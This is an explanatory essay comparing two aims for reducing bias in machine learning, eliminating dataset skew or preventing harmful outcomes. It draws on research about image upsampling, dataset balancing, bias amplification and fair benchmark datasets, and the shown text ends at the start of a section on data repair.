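# Should bias reduction in AI aim at eliminating dataset skew or at preventing harmful outcomes?

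## What skew, bias and harm mean, and what the two aims are

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program finds patterns in recorded examples and applies them to new cases. Banks, employers, hospitals and advertisers use it to make predictions about people, and these predictions often differ between men and women, or between Black and white applicants. Many researchers and companies want to make such systems less biased, but some want to correct the data a system learns from, while others care about how the system affects people.

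Suppose a company trains a model on the records of 2,000 past customers, half of them women and half men. In the records, 90% of the women and 80% of the men did what the company wanted, so the model learns to score women higher. If the company sells running shoes and wanted customers to buy a pair, men will see fewer shoe advertisements. If the company is a bank and wanted borrowers to repay their loans, it will turn away some men who would have repaid. The engineers can drop or reweight records until the two rates match, then train the model again. Or they can leave the records alone and change how the predictions are used, by changing the score needed for approval, sending close calls to a person, or deciding not to use the model for that purpose.

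The gap between 90% and 80% is a skew, meaning an uneven distribution across groups, in data or in a system's outputs. A skew may or may not be wrong. Harmful bias is a skew in a system's outputs that wrongs people or leaves them worse off.

### What people mean by "bias"

A contributor to *Five views on the foundations of data science* calls "bias" perhaps "the most useless word in data science for describing anything of value", because it covers everything from benign statistical patterns to racism. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) separates three senses for lawyers and judges. The first is a useful tendency, such as autocorrect favouring "the" over "teh", which it must do to be useful. Inductive bias, the assumptions that let a learning system choose one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well, is related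 to this sense. The second is statistical bias, a systematic gap between a model and the world it is meant to describe. For example, a tool that learned to predict lawsuits from the courts of a few jurisdictions will misjudge cases elsewhere. The third is discriminatory bias, the unfair or harmful treatment of a protected group. In US law it includes both disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a trait such as race, and disparate impact, using a neutral rule that burdens a protected group without sufficient justification.

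Their illustration is a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who slips it into a game cheats the other players. In a classroom, a teacher offers all the pupils a better grade for rolling more sixes and allows any method, so they build an identical die, and it wrongs nobody. Examining the die wouldn't distinguish the two situations, which differ in purpose, in whether everyone knows about the weighting, and in what the players agreed to. The comparison seems to favour judging by outcomes, though a casino manager might conclude the opposite, because keeping weighted dice out of the casino removes the need to watch every table for them.

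Emory and Grossman also hold that all discriminatory bias is statistical bias, but not that all statistical bias is discriminatory. The first claim is doubtful. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, describe historical bias, which can arise even when the data are perfectly measured and sampled. For example, software that learns the meanings of words from news text will place "nurse" near words for women and "engineer" near words for men. The software has reproduced its source accurately, so there is no error to correct, but it may still reinforce a stereotype in every product that uses it. The example is persuasive, and if Suresh and Guttag are right, an engineer could remove every inaccuracy from a dataset and still end up with a discriminatory system.

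### Skew in the records, harm to people

Representation skew is the gap between a group's share of the data and a chosen target share. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, give the example of an image collection with a target of half men and half women, in which 80% of the pictures show only men. The skew there is 30 percentage points. Association skew is how much more often a label or trait turns up with one group than with another. If the target is half men and half women, the 2,000 customers above have no representation skew, but they have ten percentage points of association skew. Adding more men to the records would not shrink that gap if the new men repaid at the same rate as the old ones.

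A label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, such as "repaid" or "clicked". A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Engineers can delete a protected attribute from the records, but its proxies usually remain. A proxy is a feature that carries information about something the records leave out or the rules forbid, as a postcode may carry information about race. Some proxies are hard to spot. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, who studied models that match pictures with captions, point out that such a model may link pilots with men even after its makers have removed that correlation from the data, because cockpits resemble machines and machines may be correlated with men in other pictures.

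The usual terms for harm come from a 2017 paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, and from "The Trouble with Bias", a keynote lecture Crawford gave the same year. Allocative harm occurs when a system denies a person or group a resource or an opportunity. Crawford's hypothetical example, according to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, stereotypes it or makes it invisible, even if no resource is at stake. For example, Google Photos once labelled Black people as gorillas. (Representation skew, despite the similar name, refers only to how many members of each group are in a dataset.) Representational harm can also lead to allocative harm. Latanya Sweeney reported in 2013 that searches for Black-sounding names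 brought up advertisements for criminal background checks, and an employer who sees those advertisements when looking up an applicant might then reject the applicant.

Researchers mention allocative harm more often than they work on it. In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software. Thirty of the papers gave allocative harm as a motive, and four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

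### Where each aim intervenes

Suresh and Guttag use an imaginary loan model to trace the steps by which data about the world comes to affect people's lives. The lender chooses a population, perhaps everyone in a state or only past applicants, and takes a sample from it. It decides what to record, such as income, debts, occupation and whether the person repaid an earlier loan. A learning algorithm then adjusts a model until its predictions come close to the recorded labels, and the team checks the result on records it held back. The model produces a score, say between 0 and 1. Someone chooses the cut-off that turns the score into a recommendation, which a loan officer may follow or overrule. The applicant gets the loan or doesn't, and what happens next can be recorded as data for a later model.

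People who hold the data-first aim intervene before training. They collect more examples, correct labels, or balance the data, which means removing, adding or reweighting training examples to reduce representation or association skew. People who hold the outcome-first aim start with harm to the applicant and trace it back to the step that causes it, which may be the cut-off, the loan officer's habits or the records. Either camp can also build a fairness requirement into training, a further option that Emory and Grossman list. The tools overlap a good deal, so the main difference is when to stop. Data-first engineers stop once the records meet the target, whereas outcome-first engineers continue until the system no longer harms people, whatever the records look like.

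### The case for each

The best argument for starting with the data is that a flaw there passes into the model and then into everything built on it, so one repair to the data can replace many later ones. In *PULSE*, Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) present a program that turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one by searching the output of an existing image generator, StyleGAN, for a face that would shrink down to the same blur. After noticing biased results, they reported that 72.6% of the generator's faces were white and warned that the bias extends to any downstream application of StyleGAN. People who download such a generator may not know it has this problem. The maker of a general-purpose model also cannot foresee all its uses, so the data may be one of the few places where the maker can act. Sometimes adding data is the cure, as in another of Suresh and Guttag's imagined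 cases, where a program misses heart attacks in women because it learned from too few examples, and adding records of women who had heart attacks improves it.

The outcome-first case rests on a moral premise, that only what happens to people matters, and a factual one, that a statistic about a dataset is a poor guide to it. The sequel to the heart-attack story supports the factual premise. A colleague adds many more women to the data for a hiring model that rates women poorly, and nothing changes, because the labels were ratings by human assessors and the new examples carried the same prejudice as the old. Removing information can even hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) explain in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a woman is usually less likely than a man with a comparable record to commit a violent crime later. A risk score that ignores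 sex therefore overstates women's risk and encourages harsher decisions against them, which is why Wisconsin, among others, turned to separate tools for men and women.

Blodgett and colleagues want anyone who calls a system biased to explain which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, says that focusing on debiasing datasets and algorithms is often misguided, because the methods address only some kinds of bias and can distract from worse harms. Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”*, argues that a model's design also contributes to harm, and that changing the design can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data.

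Outcomes are hard to aim at, though, because they become known late, often after someone has suffered, and many are never seen. A bank, for example, does not normally learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The moral disagreement is probably smaller than it sounds. Most people who want to eliminate dataset skew want this because they expect it to reduce harm. They therefore mostly accept the outcome-first premise, which leaves the empirical question of how much correcting the data changes outcomes. Many people also combine the two aims. For example, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls remedies for datasets and algorithms vital but criticizes current efforts for overlooking human and institutional sources of bias.

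### The 2020 dispute

PULSE also set off a well-known public argument about bias. On 20 June 2020 a Twitter user posted an image of a white man that PULSE had generated from a pixelated picture of Barack Obama. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then at Facebook, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He blamed the generator's training photographs, which were mostly of white people, and predicted that the same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on a dataset from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, answered "I'm sick of this framing", as Synced (2020) reported, and then, in a tweet reproduced by the online magazine The Gradient, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." LeCun said he had never meant that data was the only cause. He listed five causes, from the data to the way people deploy a system, but maintained that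 the bias in this case came from the data, and that the most efficient remedy was to equalise how often each category appears in training. Gebru left the conversation, and much of the later argument was about how LeCun had treated an expert in the field. Gebru's position went well beyond PULSE; she had said in a tutorial, quoted by VentureBeat, that "fairness is about society as well".

No experiment on faces could settle that wider point, but the Senegal prediction can be tested, and two groups have since run similar experiments. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) used cats and dogs. When the training set was 80% dogs and 20% cats, PULSE turned 80% of the cats into dogs but only 2% of the dogs into cats. Swapping the proportions reversed the pattern of errors, much as LeCun would expect. But a different algorithm, posterior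 sampling, made roughly as many mistakes on cats as on dogs when trained on the same mostly-dog set.

This happens because the odds start at four to one in favour of a dog. If a blurred picture is at most twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog, the odds still favour a dog by at least two to one, so a program that always gives its best guess produces a dog every time. Posterior sampling picks at random in proportion to the odds, so it produces a cat a third of the time for the most cat-like pictures.

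In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) trained several methods separately on two sets of human faces. In one set, more than 80% of the faces were labeled "White"; the other had roughly equal numbers from seven racial categories. They used a classifier to count how often the sharpened face changed race. With the balanced set, the rate fell from 65% to 59% for PULSE, from 68% to 36% for DDRM, and from 33% to 31% for posterior sampling. The balanced set was also about four times larger, so its size may explain some of the gains. Balance improved every method's fairness scores, but the choice of algorithm mattered at least as much, and PULSE stayed strongly biased. When the researchers gave PULSE images too blurred to show any sign of race, the version trained on the balanced set no longer produced white faces, and almost all the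 faces it produced came out as Southeast Asian or Latino.

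## Whether a dataset can be free of skew, and whether a model could learn from it

A more balanced training set improved PULSE but did not fully fix it. Some critics of the data-first aim go further and argue that eliminating skew is the wrong goal even in principle, either because a model could learn nothing from a dataset without skew or because nobody could build one. The first claim is mostly mistaken. The second is correct if "without skew" means without any skew at all, but few people who work on data need anything so strict.

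### Why a learner needs preferences

The claim about learning draws on an old result about inductive bias. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Mitchell (1980) argued that a program that chooses hypotheses only because they fit the training examples cannot classify anything it has not already seen.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) shows why with an example. Bowls of oatmeal can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A hypothesis labels each kind tasty or not tasty, so there are 2⁸ = 256 hypotheses. If a learner has tried six kinds and disliked them all, four hypotheses still fit: both untried kinds are tasty, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. For each untried kind, two of the four predict a tasty bowl and two predict a bad one, so a learner that treats them alike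 has no basis for choosing. Trying a seventh kind would settle that kind but leave the same tie for the eighth. To predict whether an untried kind is tasty, the learner must prefer some hypotheses to others, perhaps simple ones such as "all oatmeal is bad", and this preference is its inductive bias.

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved related results about learning algorithms, which became known as the no-free-lunch theorems. In a yes-or-no problem, if every possible way of labelling the cases is equally likely, every algorithm gets half of the unseen cases wrong on average. In the oatmeal example, suppose someone predicts each morning, for three days, whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how the previous days went. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction algorithms. Each algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two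 mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. This is true whether the algorithm predicts more of the same or the reverse. Engineers often choose between methods by cross-validation, which means picking the one that does best on held-back records. Wolpert (1996) showed in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, averaged over all possible labellings, picking the one that does worst is just as good.

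That claim depends mostly on taking an average that treats all histories as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since past observations then give no information about the next one. They keep only Mitchell's lesson that a procedure that maps data to predictions must have some inductive bias.

Real data are also very unlike the average case. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets. Most of these labels compressed a good deal, which is a sign of pattern, whereas random labels hardly compress at all. They also rearranged tables of data, including records of clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random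 ones. A general preference for simple patterns therefore seems to work across many kinds of data, and engineers do not need a new set of assumptions for every problem.

Inductive bias is a property of the learner, not a skew in the data, and a learner that prefers simple rules need not favor either sex. The argument that biased data are unavoidable or even desirable because every learner needs bias uses "bias" in two different senses.

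### What a model needs from its data

A better argument is that a dataset free of skew would give a model no basis for making different predictions about different people. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 customers, 100 of whom clicked on an advertisement for running shoes. Its engineers reweight the records until every feature is independent of clicking, so that the click rate is 10% among women, among men, in each town, and so on. They must also do this for combinations of features. If young men and older women clicked at 20% and everyone else never did, with equal numbers in all four groups, then neither age nor sex alone would help to predict a click, but the two together would. Once the engineers have removed every such pattern, the best prediction is 10% for everyone. If the company then shows the advertisement to 200 people, it should expect 20 clicks, whomever it picks.

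So a model needs some regularities. The original records might show whether it needs the ones tied to sex. Suppose half of the 1,000 customers are women, and that 140 women and 60 men had looked at running shoes on the company's website. Of these 200 people, 40% clicked, compared with 2.5% of the other 800 customers, and within each group the rate was the same for women and men. Overall, 13% of the women and 7% of the men clicked. The table gives the results of four ways to choose 200 people.

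| How the company chooses | Women and men who see the advertisement | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | about 100 and 100 | 20 |
| By sex alone | 200 and 0 | 26 |
| By pages viewed | 140 and 60 | 80 |
| By pages viewed, with equal numbers of each sex | 100 and 100 | 65 |

A company that knows which pages people viewed can delete the sex column and lose nothing. The advertisement will still reach more women than men, because pages viewed is a proxy for sex. Removing that skew as well loses the company 15 of its 80 clicks, but it still does more than three times as well as chance. The loss would be larger if the useful feature followed sex more closely. If all 200 viewers had been women, the equal split would have brought in only 42 or 43 clicks. A company can weigh the loss of clicks against the benefit of removing the skew, and the argument from learning gives no reason to think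 the loss is always prohibitive.

### When a group trait carries information

In that example, using customers' sex gained the company six extra clicks, but only while it had no record of the pages they viewed. Sex was a poor proxy for an interest in running. A model given only a customer's sex assigns a score of 7% to each of the 60 men who had looked at running shoes, although 40% of them click. The company can fix this by recording page views, after which sex adds nothing to the prediction.

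Real systems show a similar pattern. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) tested image software on FHIBE, their Sony AI collection of photographs with unusually detailed labels. Software that checks whether two photographs show the same face was less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her/hers", which the researchers traced to a greater variety of hairstyles. RetinaFace, a program that finds faces in pictures, did worse on people who use "he/him/his", partly because more of them were bald. A program that finds whole people seemed to do better on darker skin, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference by skin tone in pictures showing most of the body.

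These are correlations, and researchers who look at only some of the pictures can miss a small gap. Still, the correlations change what a developer should do. Xiang and colleagues suggest making the face-matching software less sensitive to changes of hairstyle instead of collecting more photographs of the group for which it works less well.

Sometimes the trait itself matters, as in the earlier example of women's risk scores. *AI for health* (Varoquaux, 2025) gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin and do not work well on dark skin. Doctors also based cardiac procedures on men's symptoms and anatomy, which differ from women's. Making such medical records independent of sex or skin tone would erase information that doctors need. Collecting more data about these patients, with the trait recorded, helps them.

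Accurate information can also be the wrong thing to use. If a model learns from past salaries what someone should earn, sex will be a useful predictor, because employers paid women less than equally qualified men. Varoquaux points out that the model will repeat this underpayment. It will do so even though sex has no bearing on what employers ought to pay. Testing the model's accuracy against the same records would not reveal the problem, because the records contain the underpayment (one form of label bias).

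### Skew compared with what?

Even if a skew-free dataset would be useful, its makers would have to decide what counts as skew-free. Representation skew depends on the target share they choose, which statisticians would call a reference distribution.

Suppose a company wants 1,000 photographs of nurses in a country where 90% of nurses are women. To match the population, it needs 900 photographs of women. If it wants equal shares, it needs 500. If its only customer is a hospital where 30% of the nurses are men, it might aim for 700. If it wants to depict a fairer world, in which nobody discourages boys from becoming nurses, it has to guess the number, because no census can provide it. A collection that meets one of these targets is skewed when measured against the others. For example, a collection with 900 photographs of women matches the population but is 40 percentage points away from equal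 shares.

Each target suits some purposes. To estimate how many mistakes face-recognition software will make at the hospital, the company should test it on the hospital's own mix of staff. To find out whether the software is worse for men, it should test equal numbers of men and women. If the true error rate is 10%, a test on 100 men has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and a test on 500 men has a margin of less than three. The choice is harder for a picture generator asked for "a nurse", because people disagree about whether its pictures should resemble the profession today.

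A few kinds of object are very common in the world and most are rare. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) notes that the makers of the SUN image collection roughly kept these natural frequencies, while the makers of ImageNet aimed for approximately equal numbers of each kind. The paper presents a program, also called REVISE, that searches an image collection for unusual patterns and leaves the user to decide which ones are a problem. The paper says that creating an "unbiased" dataset "may not be a realistic goal", partly because nobody has settled how to balance the world as it is against the world as we want it to be.

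Their other reasons are practical. Modern collections have a vast number of categories, and photographs are hard to get from places where few people are online. Even giving each country its exact share of the images may not be enough, because visitors may have taken most of them. YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, includes pictures from 196 countries, but Wang and colleagues estimate that visitors took most of the pictures from about 47% of these countries.

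The labels used to measure skew can be skewed too. Wang and colleagues looked at people in COCO, a widely used image dataset, who were too small to identify or whose faces a detector could not find. Annotators had labelled 77% of them male. An engineer who used those labels to balance the sexes would be balancing the annotators' guesses about each person's sex.

Torralba and Efros remark in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) that a bias-free picture of the visual world makes little sense without an observer and a task, since a wandering human and a wandering bird see very different things. They add that researchers could measure how far a dataset departs from the real visual world only by comparing it with a record of that world, which would be another dataset and might be biased itself.

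Varoquaux argues that the purpose of a dataset matters even when it contains the right people. If a model compares people who have just spent two days in hospital with people who stayed at home, it will find the hospital patients in worse health. That comparison is accurate and useful for predicting how much care people will need next month. But it is badly misleading for deciding whether to admit a patient, because it makes hospitals look dangerous. To judge the effect of admission, a model must allow for how ill people were beforehand. Varoquaux concludes that there is no absolute notion of unbiased data, only data well suited to a particular goal.

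### The arithmetic of balancing everything

Even if engineers agreed on a target, they might not be able to reach it. The simplest target is equal shares. Balancing a set of photographs across just four traits (two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and 40 occupations) requires equal numbers for every combination of traits, and there are 2 × 5 × 4 × 40 = 1,600 combinations. At 1,000 photographs each, the dataset would need 1.6 million, and some combinations would be hard to fill because few judges are in their early twenties and few professional footballers are over 60. Each additional yes-or-no trait, such as whether the person wears glasses or is indoors, doubles the number of combinations, so ten more would bring it to over 1.6 million.

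Engineers can set an easier target by balancing each trait against occupation separately, which takes 80 cells for sex, 200 for ethnic group and 160 for age. This removes the most obvious associations but misses combinations of traits. The collection might show as many women as men in every job, and as many young people as old, while all the women are young and all the men are old.

Unlabelled traits are harder to balance because engineers cannot adjust for what they have not recorded. Correcting one trait may also disturb the balance of another. Wang and colleagues found that pizzas in the COCO dataset tend to fill the picture. To vary an object's size, they suggest searching for it together with something else. Searching for "pizza and classroom" returns smaller pizzas, while "pizza and broccoli" returns larger ones. They acknowledge that relying heavily on a search like the second could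 leave a dataset with too many images of pizza with broccoli.

Sony's collection of more than 10,000 photographs illustrates how quickly real data thin out when people are sorted by several attributes at once. Xiang and colleagues divide people by five age groups, six categories of pronoun, 20 regions of ancestry and six skin tones, which gives 3,600 possible combinations. The photographs include 1,234 of these, and half of those have nine images or fewer.

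### Telling datasets apart

If two image collections were both fair samples of the same visual world, nobody could tell which one a new picture came from. Torralba and Efros used this idea to check whether efforts to collect varied, representative pictures had worked, in a game called Name That Dataset. They trained a simple classifier to name the source of an image, using 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known collections. On images it had not seen, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

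The collections had different aims, and some had more city scenes while others had more countryside, so the result might reflect subject matter alone. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five collections. The classifier scored 61%, against 20% for guessing. One collection had a strong bias towards side views, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars. These differences affected performance. Programs trained to pick out pictures containing cars scored an average of 53.4% on new images from the same collection and 27.5% on images from the others.

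More than a decade later, Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with a modern neural network and much larger collections, whose makers had tried to make them diverse. The collections were YFCC, which came from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, two sets of captioned pictures from the wider internet. After training on a million images from each, the network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With six collections, its accuracy was still 69.2%. Twenty machine-learning researchers tried the three-collection version, with unlimited time and free access to the training images, and averaged 45.4%.

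The two scores are not directly comparable, because this game had three possible answers and the original had 12. But the later score of 84.7% does show that all three collections differ from one another. If any two had been drawn from the same distribution, even a perfect classifier would have had to guess between them and could have expected to score no more than about 67%. At most one of the three can therefore match any given reference distribution.

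Liu and He also ruled out two trivial explanations. The network might have recognised file compression or other technical traces, so they blurred the images, added noise, or shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and accuracy never fell below 68%. It might also have memorised the pictures, so they drew three sets at random from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could memorise small training sets, but on new images it did no better than guessing. In the original task, then, the network must have learned general differences between the datasets' pictures. People who tried the task mentioned white backgrounds in DataComp, cartoons in CC, and people and scenery in YFCC.

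This is good evidence that the way people collect pictures skews a dataset, even when they gather millions and aim for variety. It is poor evidence about harm, since a skew towards white backgrounds, for example, harms nobody. Liu and He make this distinction themselves, noting that a dataset of indoor furniture is mostly free of social bias but extremely unrepresentative of the world. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), a follow-up that looked for the exact differences between such collections, also studies how well they cover the world's objects and concepts and does not address social fairness.

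The test can also miss the skews that people worry about most. Suppose someone randomly splits a collection of faces that is 80% white. A classifier could not tell the halves apart, so they would pass the test, even though each would still be about 80% white.

### Data fit for a purpose

A defender of the data-first aim can accept nearly all of this. Engineers need only a dataset that is good enough for a stated purpose, which is roughly how the EU's AI Act words its duties on data quality. They can describe the people a system will serve, list the groups for which it must work, and check before release whether the data cover those groups. Varoquaux writes that pulse oximeters failed on dark skin because the clinical studies had too few patients with dark skin. The makers could have recruited more such patients without first defining an unbiased sample of humanity.

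The older experiments also support this reply. Torralba and Efros found that, in training a system for the PASCAL dataset's own test, it took about four examples of cars from another dataset, LabelMe, to help as much as one from PASCAL. An engineer who knows where a system will operate can therefore get more from a small amount of matching data than from a large amount of whatever is available. When the engineer is less sure where it will operate, mixing sources can help. Liu and He found that networks always did best on the dataset they had trained on, but a network trained on an equal mixture of six datasets, with no more images in total, did best on average.

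The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom consented and were paid. About 45% of the images come from Africa, compared with an estimated 3% in COCO. Africa has a little under a fifth of the world's people, so relative to population it is heavily underrepresented in COCO and heavily overrepresented in FHIBE. The surplus suits FHIBE's purpose, which is to test whether software works for groups underrepresented in other datasets, because such a test needs plenty of examples from those groups.

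According to Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, Sony planned roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but the dataset ended up with too many young people and too few older ones. Lighter skin is also under-represented. The rules for taking part created other gaps, because Sony excluded residents of mainland China and of four US states and required everyone to pass a short English test.

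The attempt to balance the groups also made balance harder to achieve. The firms that recruited participants paid more for people who were hard to find, such as older people, which gave others a reason to send in photographs of strangers. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images, which were more likely to show older people and people with lighter skin, two groups the finished collection lacks.

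FHIBE still proved useful, as the findings about hairstyles and baldness show. Software that finds people in pictures did better on lighter skin in an earlier test collection, FACET, but better on darker skin in FHIBE. FHIBE's labels helped to explain this contradiction, because the researchers could use them to trace much of the gap in FHIBE to how much of the body was visible. Someone with only one of the two collections might have confidently fixed the wrong problem. But FHIBE may overstate how well programs perform. Its subjects tend to stand near the centre of the picture and close to the camera, and many programs score better on it than on pictures taken from the web.

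The larger limit is cost. Sony paid about $10.75 for each image it collected and discarded nearly two-thirds of them. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost around $450,000 more, and 25 researchers, engineers and managers worked on the project at least part-time over two to three years. At $10.75 an image, the 1.6 million photographs in the balancing example would cost about $17 million, which a large company could afford. A billion images, the size of DataComp, would cost nearly $11 billion. FHIBE's terms also forbid training models on it, except for tools that detect or reduce bias. FHIBE is therefore strong evidence that people can build a good test set, but only weak evidence that they could build training data for a large model the same way.

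"Fit for purpose" is a better standard than "unbiased", but accepting it means accepting part of the outcome-first view. To decide whether data are fit, engineers have to say what the system will do, for whom, and which failures would matter. Wang and colleagues recommend this approach for datasets behind real products, where they want an understanding of the likely harms to guide any correction. Their example is removing people from pictures, which may be sensible for a test of object recognition but makes no sense for a self-driving car.

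The standard is hardest to apply to general-purpose models, where correcting the data early looked most attractive. Liu and He observe that people often assemble the largest image collections without a particular task in mind, for models that others will adapt later. The makers of such a model can still find and fill large gaps, such as almost no pictures from a whole continent. But they have no single purpose by which to judge how many of those pictures would be enough.

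## What balancing the training data changes in a model

Once the makers of a model have agreed on a target and recorded the traits they care about, they can balance the data and train on it. Experiments on photographs and on financial and criminal records mostly find that balancing makes a model's outputs less skewed, but often by much less than it changes the data.

### How engineers balance data

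The bank with 1,000 female and 1,000 male past borrowers, of whom 90% of the women and 80% of the men repaid, can equalize the two rates by subsampling, adding records or reweighting. Subsampling means dropping records. If the bank drops 111 of the 200 men who defaulted, the men's repayment rate rises to 90%, but men then make up only 47% of the records. To reach the same rate by adding records, it would need 1,000 more men, all of whom repaid. Reweighting makes some records count for more than others in training. If each woman who defaulted counts as 1.5 records and each man who defaulted as 0.75, with small adjustments for those who repaid, both groups have a repayment rate of 85% and stay equal in size.

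A large neural network may be able to fit every training example whatever its weight, in which case reweighting the data changes little. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues chose subsampling instead because it has tended to work better.

They also give formulas for the two kinds of skew. Let sₖ be 1 if a record belongs to group k and 0 if not, let πₖ be the target share for that group, and let E stand for the average over the dataset. Then:

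representation skew = the largest value, over all groups k, of |πₖ − E[sₖ]|

Let yᵣ be 1 if a record carries label r and 0 if not. Then:

association skew = the largest value, over all groups k and labels r, of |E[yᵣ | sₖ = 1] − E[yᵣ | sₖ = 0]|

For the borrowers, the formulas give |0.5 − 0.5| = 0 and |0.9 − 0.8| = 0.1. Both formulas measure the worst case, so one badly skewed occupation gives a dataset a high score even if all the others are balanced. Similar formulas measure the skew in a model's outputs, using its predictions instead of the recorded labels.

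The balancing program M4 gives each record a weight between 0 and 1. It looks for weights that bring each group close to its target share, both in the whole dataset and among the records with each label. It then samples records according to those weights. On the data it was tested on, M4 could keep about 90% of the examples.

### When a model exaggerates its data

A model's outputs can be more skewed than its training data, so balancing the data may not balance the outputs. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) documented this effect, called bias amplification, in a model trained on imSitu, a collection of pictures of activities. Women were about 66% of the people cooking in the training pictures, but 84% in the model's predictions for new ones. A model trained only for accuracy can amplify skew because it does best by giving the more common answer when a picture is ambiguous.

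That model had to name the person's sex. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, 2018) tested whether amplification also happens when a model doesn't have to do this, and whether balancing the data prevents it. (The lead author is not the Wang of the REVISE paper.) They used COCO photographs of people, inferred each person's sex from the captions, and trained a neural network to list the objects in each picture.

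A second program, the "attacker", was then trained to guess the person's sex from the list of objects alone. Its accuracy when given the correct labels is the dataset leakage, and its accuracy when given the network's outputs is the model leakage. Random guessing would score 50%, because the attackers' data contained equal numbers of men and women.

On the original data, dataset leakage was 67.72% and model leakage was 70.46%. Subtracting one from the other understates amplification, because the network makes mistakes, and random mistakes would hide some of the information about sex. The researchers therefore flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the network's predictions, which reduced dataset leakage to 60.53%. Amplification is model leakage minus this adjusted figure, or 70.46 − 60.53 = 9.93 points.

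Next they dropped images until, for every object, neither sex appeared more than three times as often as the other. They then lowered the limit to twice as often, and finally to about equally often. In the COCO results below, mean average precision is a score out of 100 for how well the network recognises objects.

| Largest ratio between the sexes for any object | Images | Dataset leakage (%) | Model leakage (%) | Amplification (points) | Mean average precision |
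|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 22,826 | 67.72 | 70.46 | 9.93 | 58.23 |
| 3 to 1 | 17,474 | 62.00 | 67.78 | 10.28 | 57.04 |
| 2 to 1 | 15,473 | 56.77 | 64.45 | 9.73 | 56.21 |
| About 1 to 1 | 6,156 | 53.15 | 63.22 | 10.37 | 48.23 |

Fully balancing the data removed about four-fifths of the dataset's leakage above the 50% expected from guessing, but only about a third of the model's. Amplification did not fall at all. That figure alone understates the effect of balancing, because the network's outputs revealed less about sex than before, though still far more than the balanced labels did.

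The ten-point drop in precision is a poor measure of the effect of balancing alone, because the fully balanced set had only 27% as many images as the original, and networks trained on less data usually do worse. The results do not include an unbalanced set of the same size, which would have separated the two effects. The 2-to-1 limit was a much better tradeoff, since it achieved most of the reduction in model leakage and lowered precision by only two points.

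The results on imSitu were more discouraging. Balancing cut dataset leakage from 68.26% to 53.99%, while model leakage went only from 76.93% to 74.83%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the network relies on unlabelled things in the pictures. Suppose a dataset shows as many men cooking as women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking pictures. The network may then treat a child as a sign of cooking. If children also appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset, the network will predict cooking for too many women. COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object, so its pictures contain many unlabelled things that could have this effect. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

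The leakage figures may also overstate what someone could learn about a person's sex from the network's final list of objects. The attacker on the dataset received yes-or-no labels, whereas the attacker on the network received numerical scores, which contain more information. A low score and a very low score for "tie" both mean that no tie was detected, but the difference may still help reveal the person's sex.

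Changing the training method worked better than changing the data. The researchers added a critic, a program that predicts the person's sex from the network's internal representation of the picture, and trained the network to recognise objects while making those predictions inaccurate. With the original, unbalanced photographs, this reduced amplification to 4.57 points, and precision fell only to 56.35. Using the critic with the fully balanced data reduced amplification to 2.51, but precision fell to 43.71.

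### Did they balance the right thing?

Agarwal, Muku and colleagues (2021), in *Does Data Repair Lead to Fair Models?*, reply that balancing the data can work if engineers do more than equalize the numbers of men and women shown with each object. They also want the pictures of each sex to be spread evenly across the objects, so that women, for example, appear with skis about as often as with forks.

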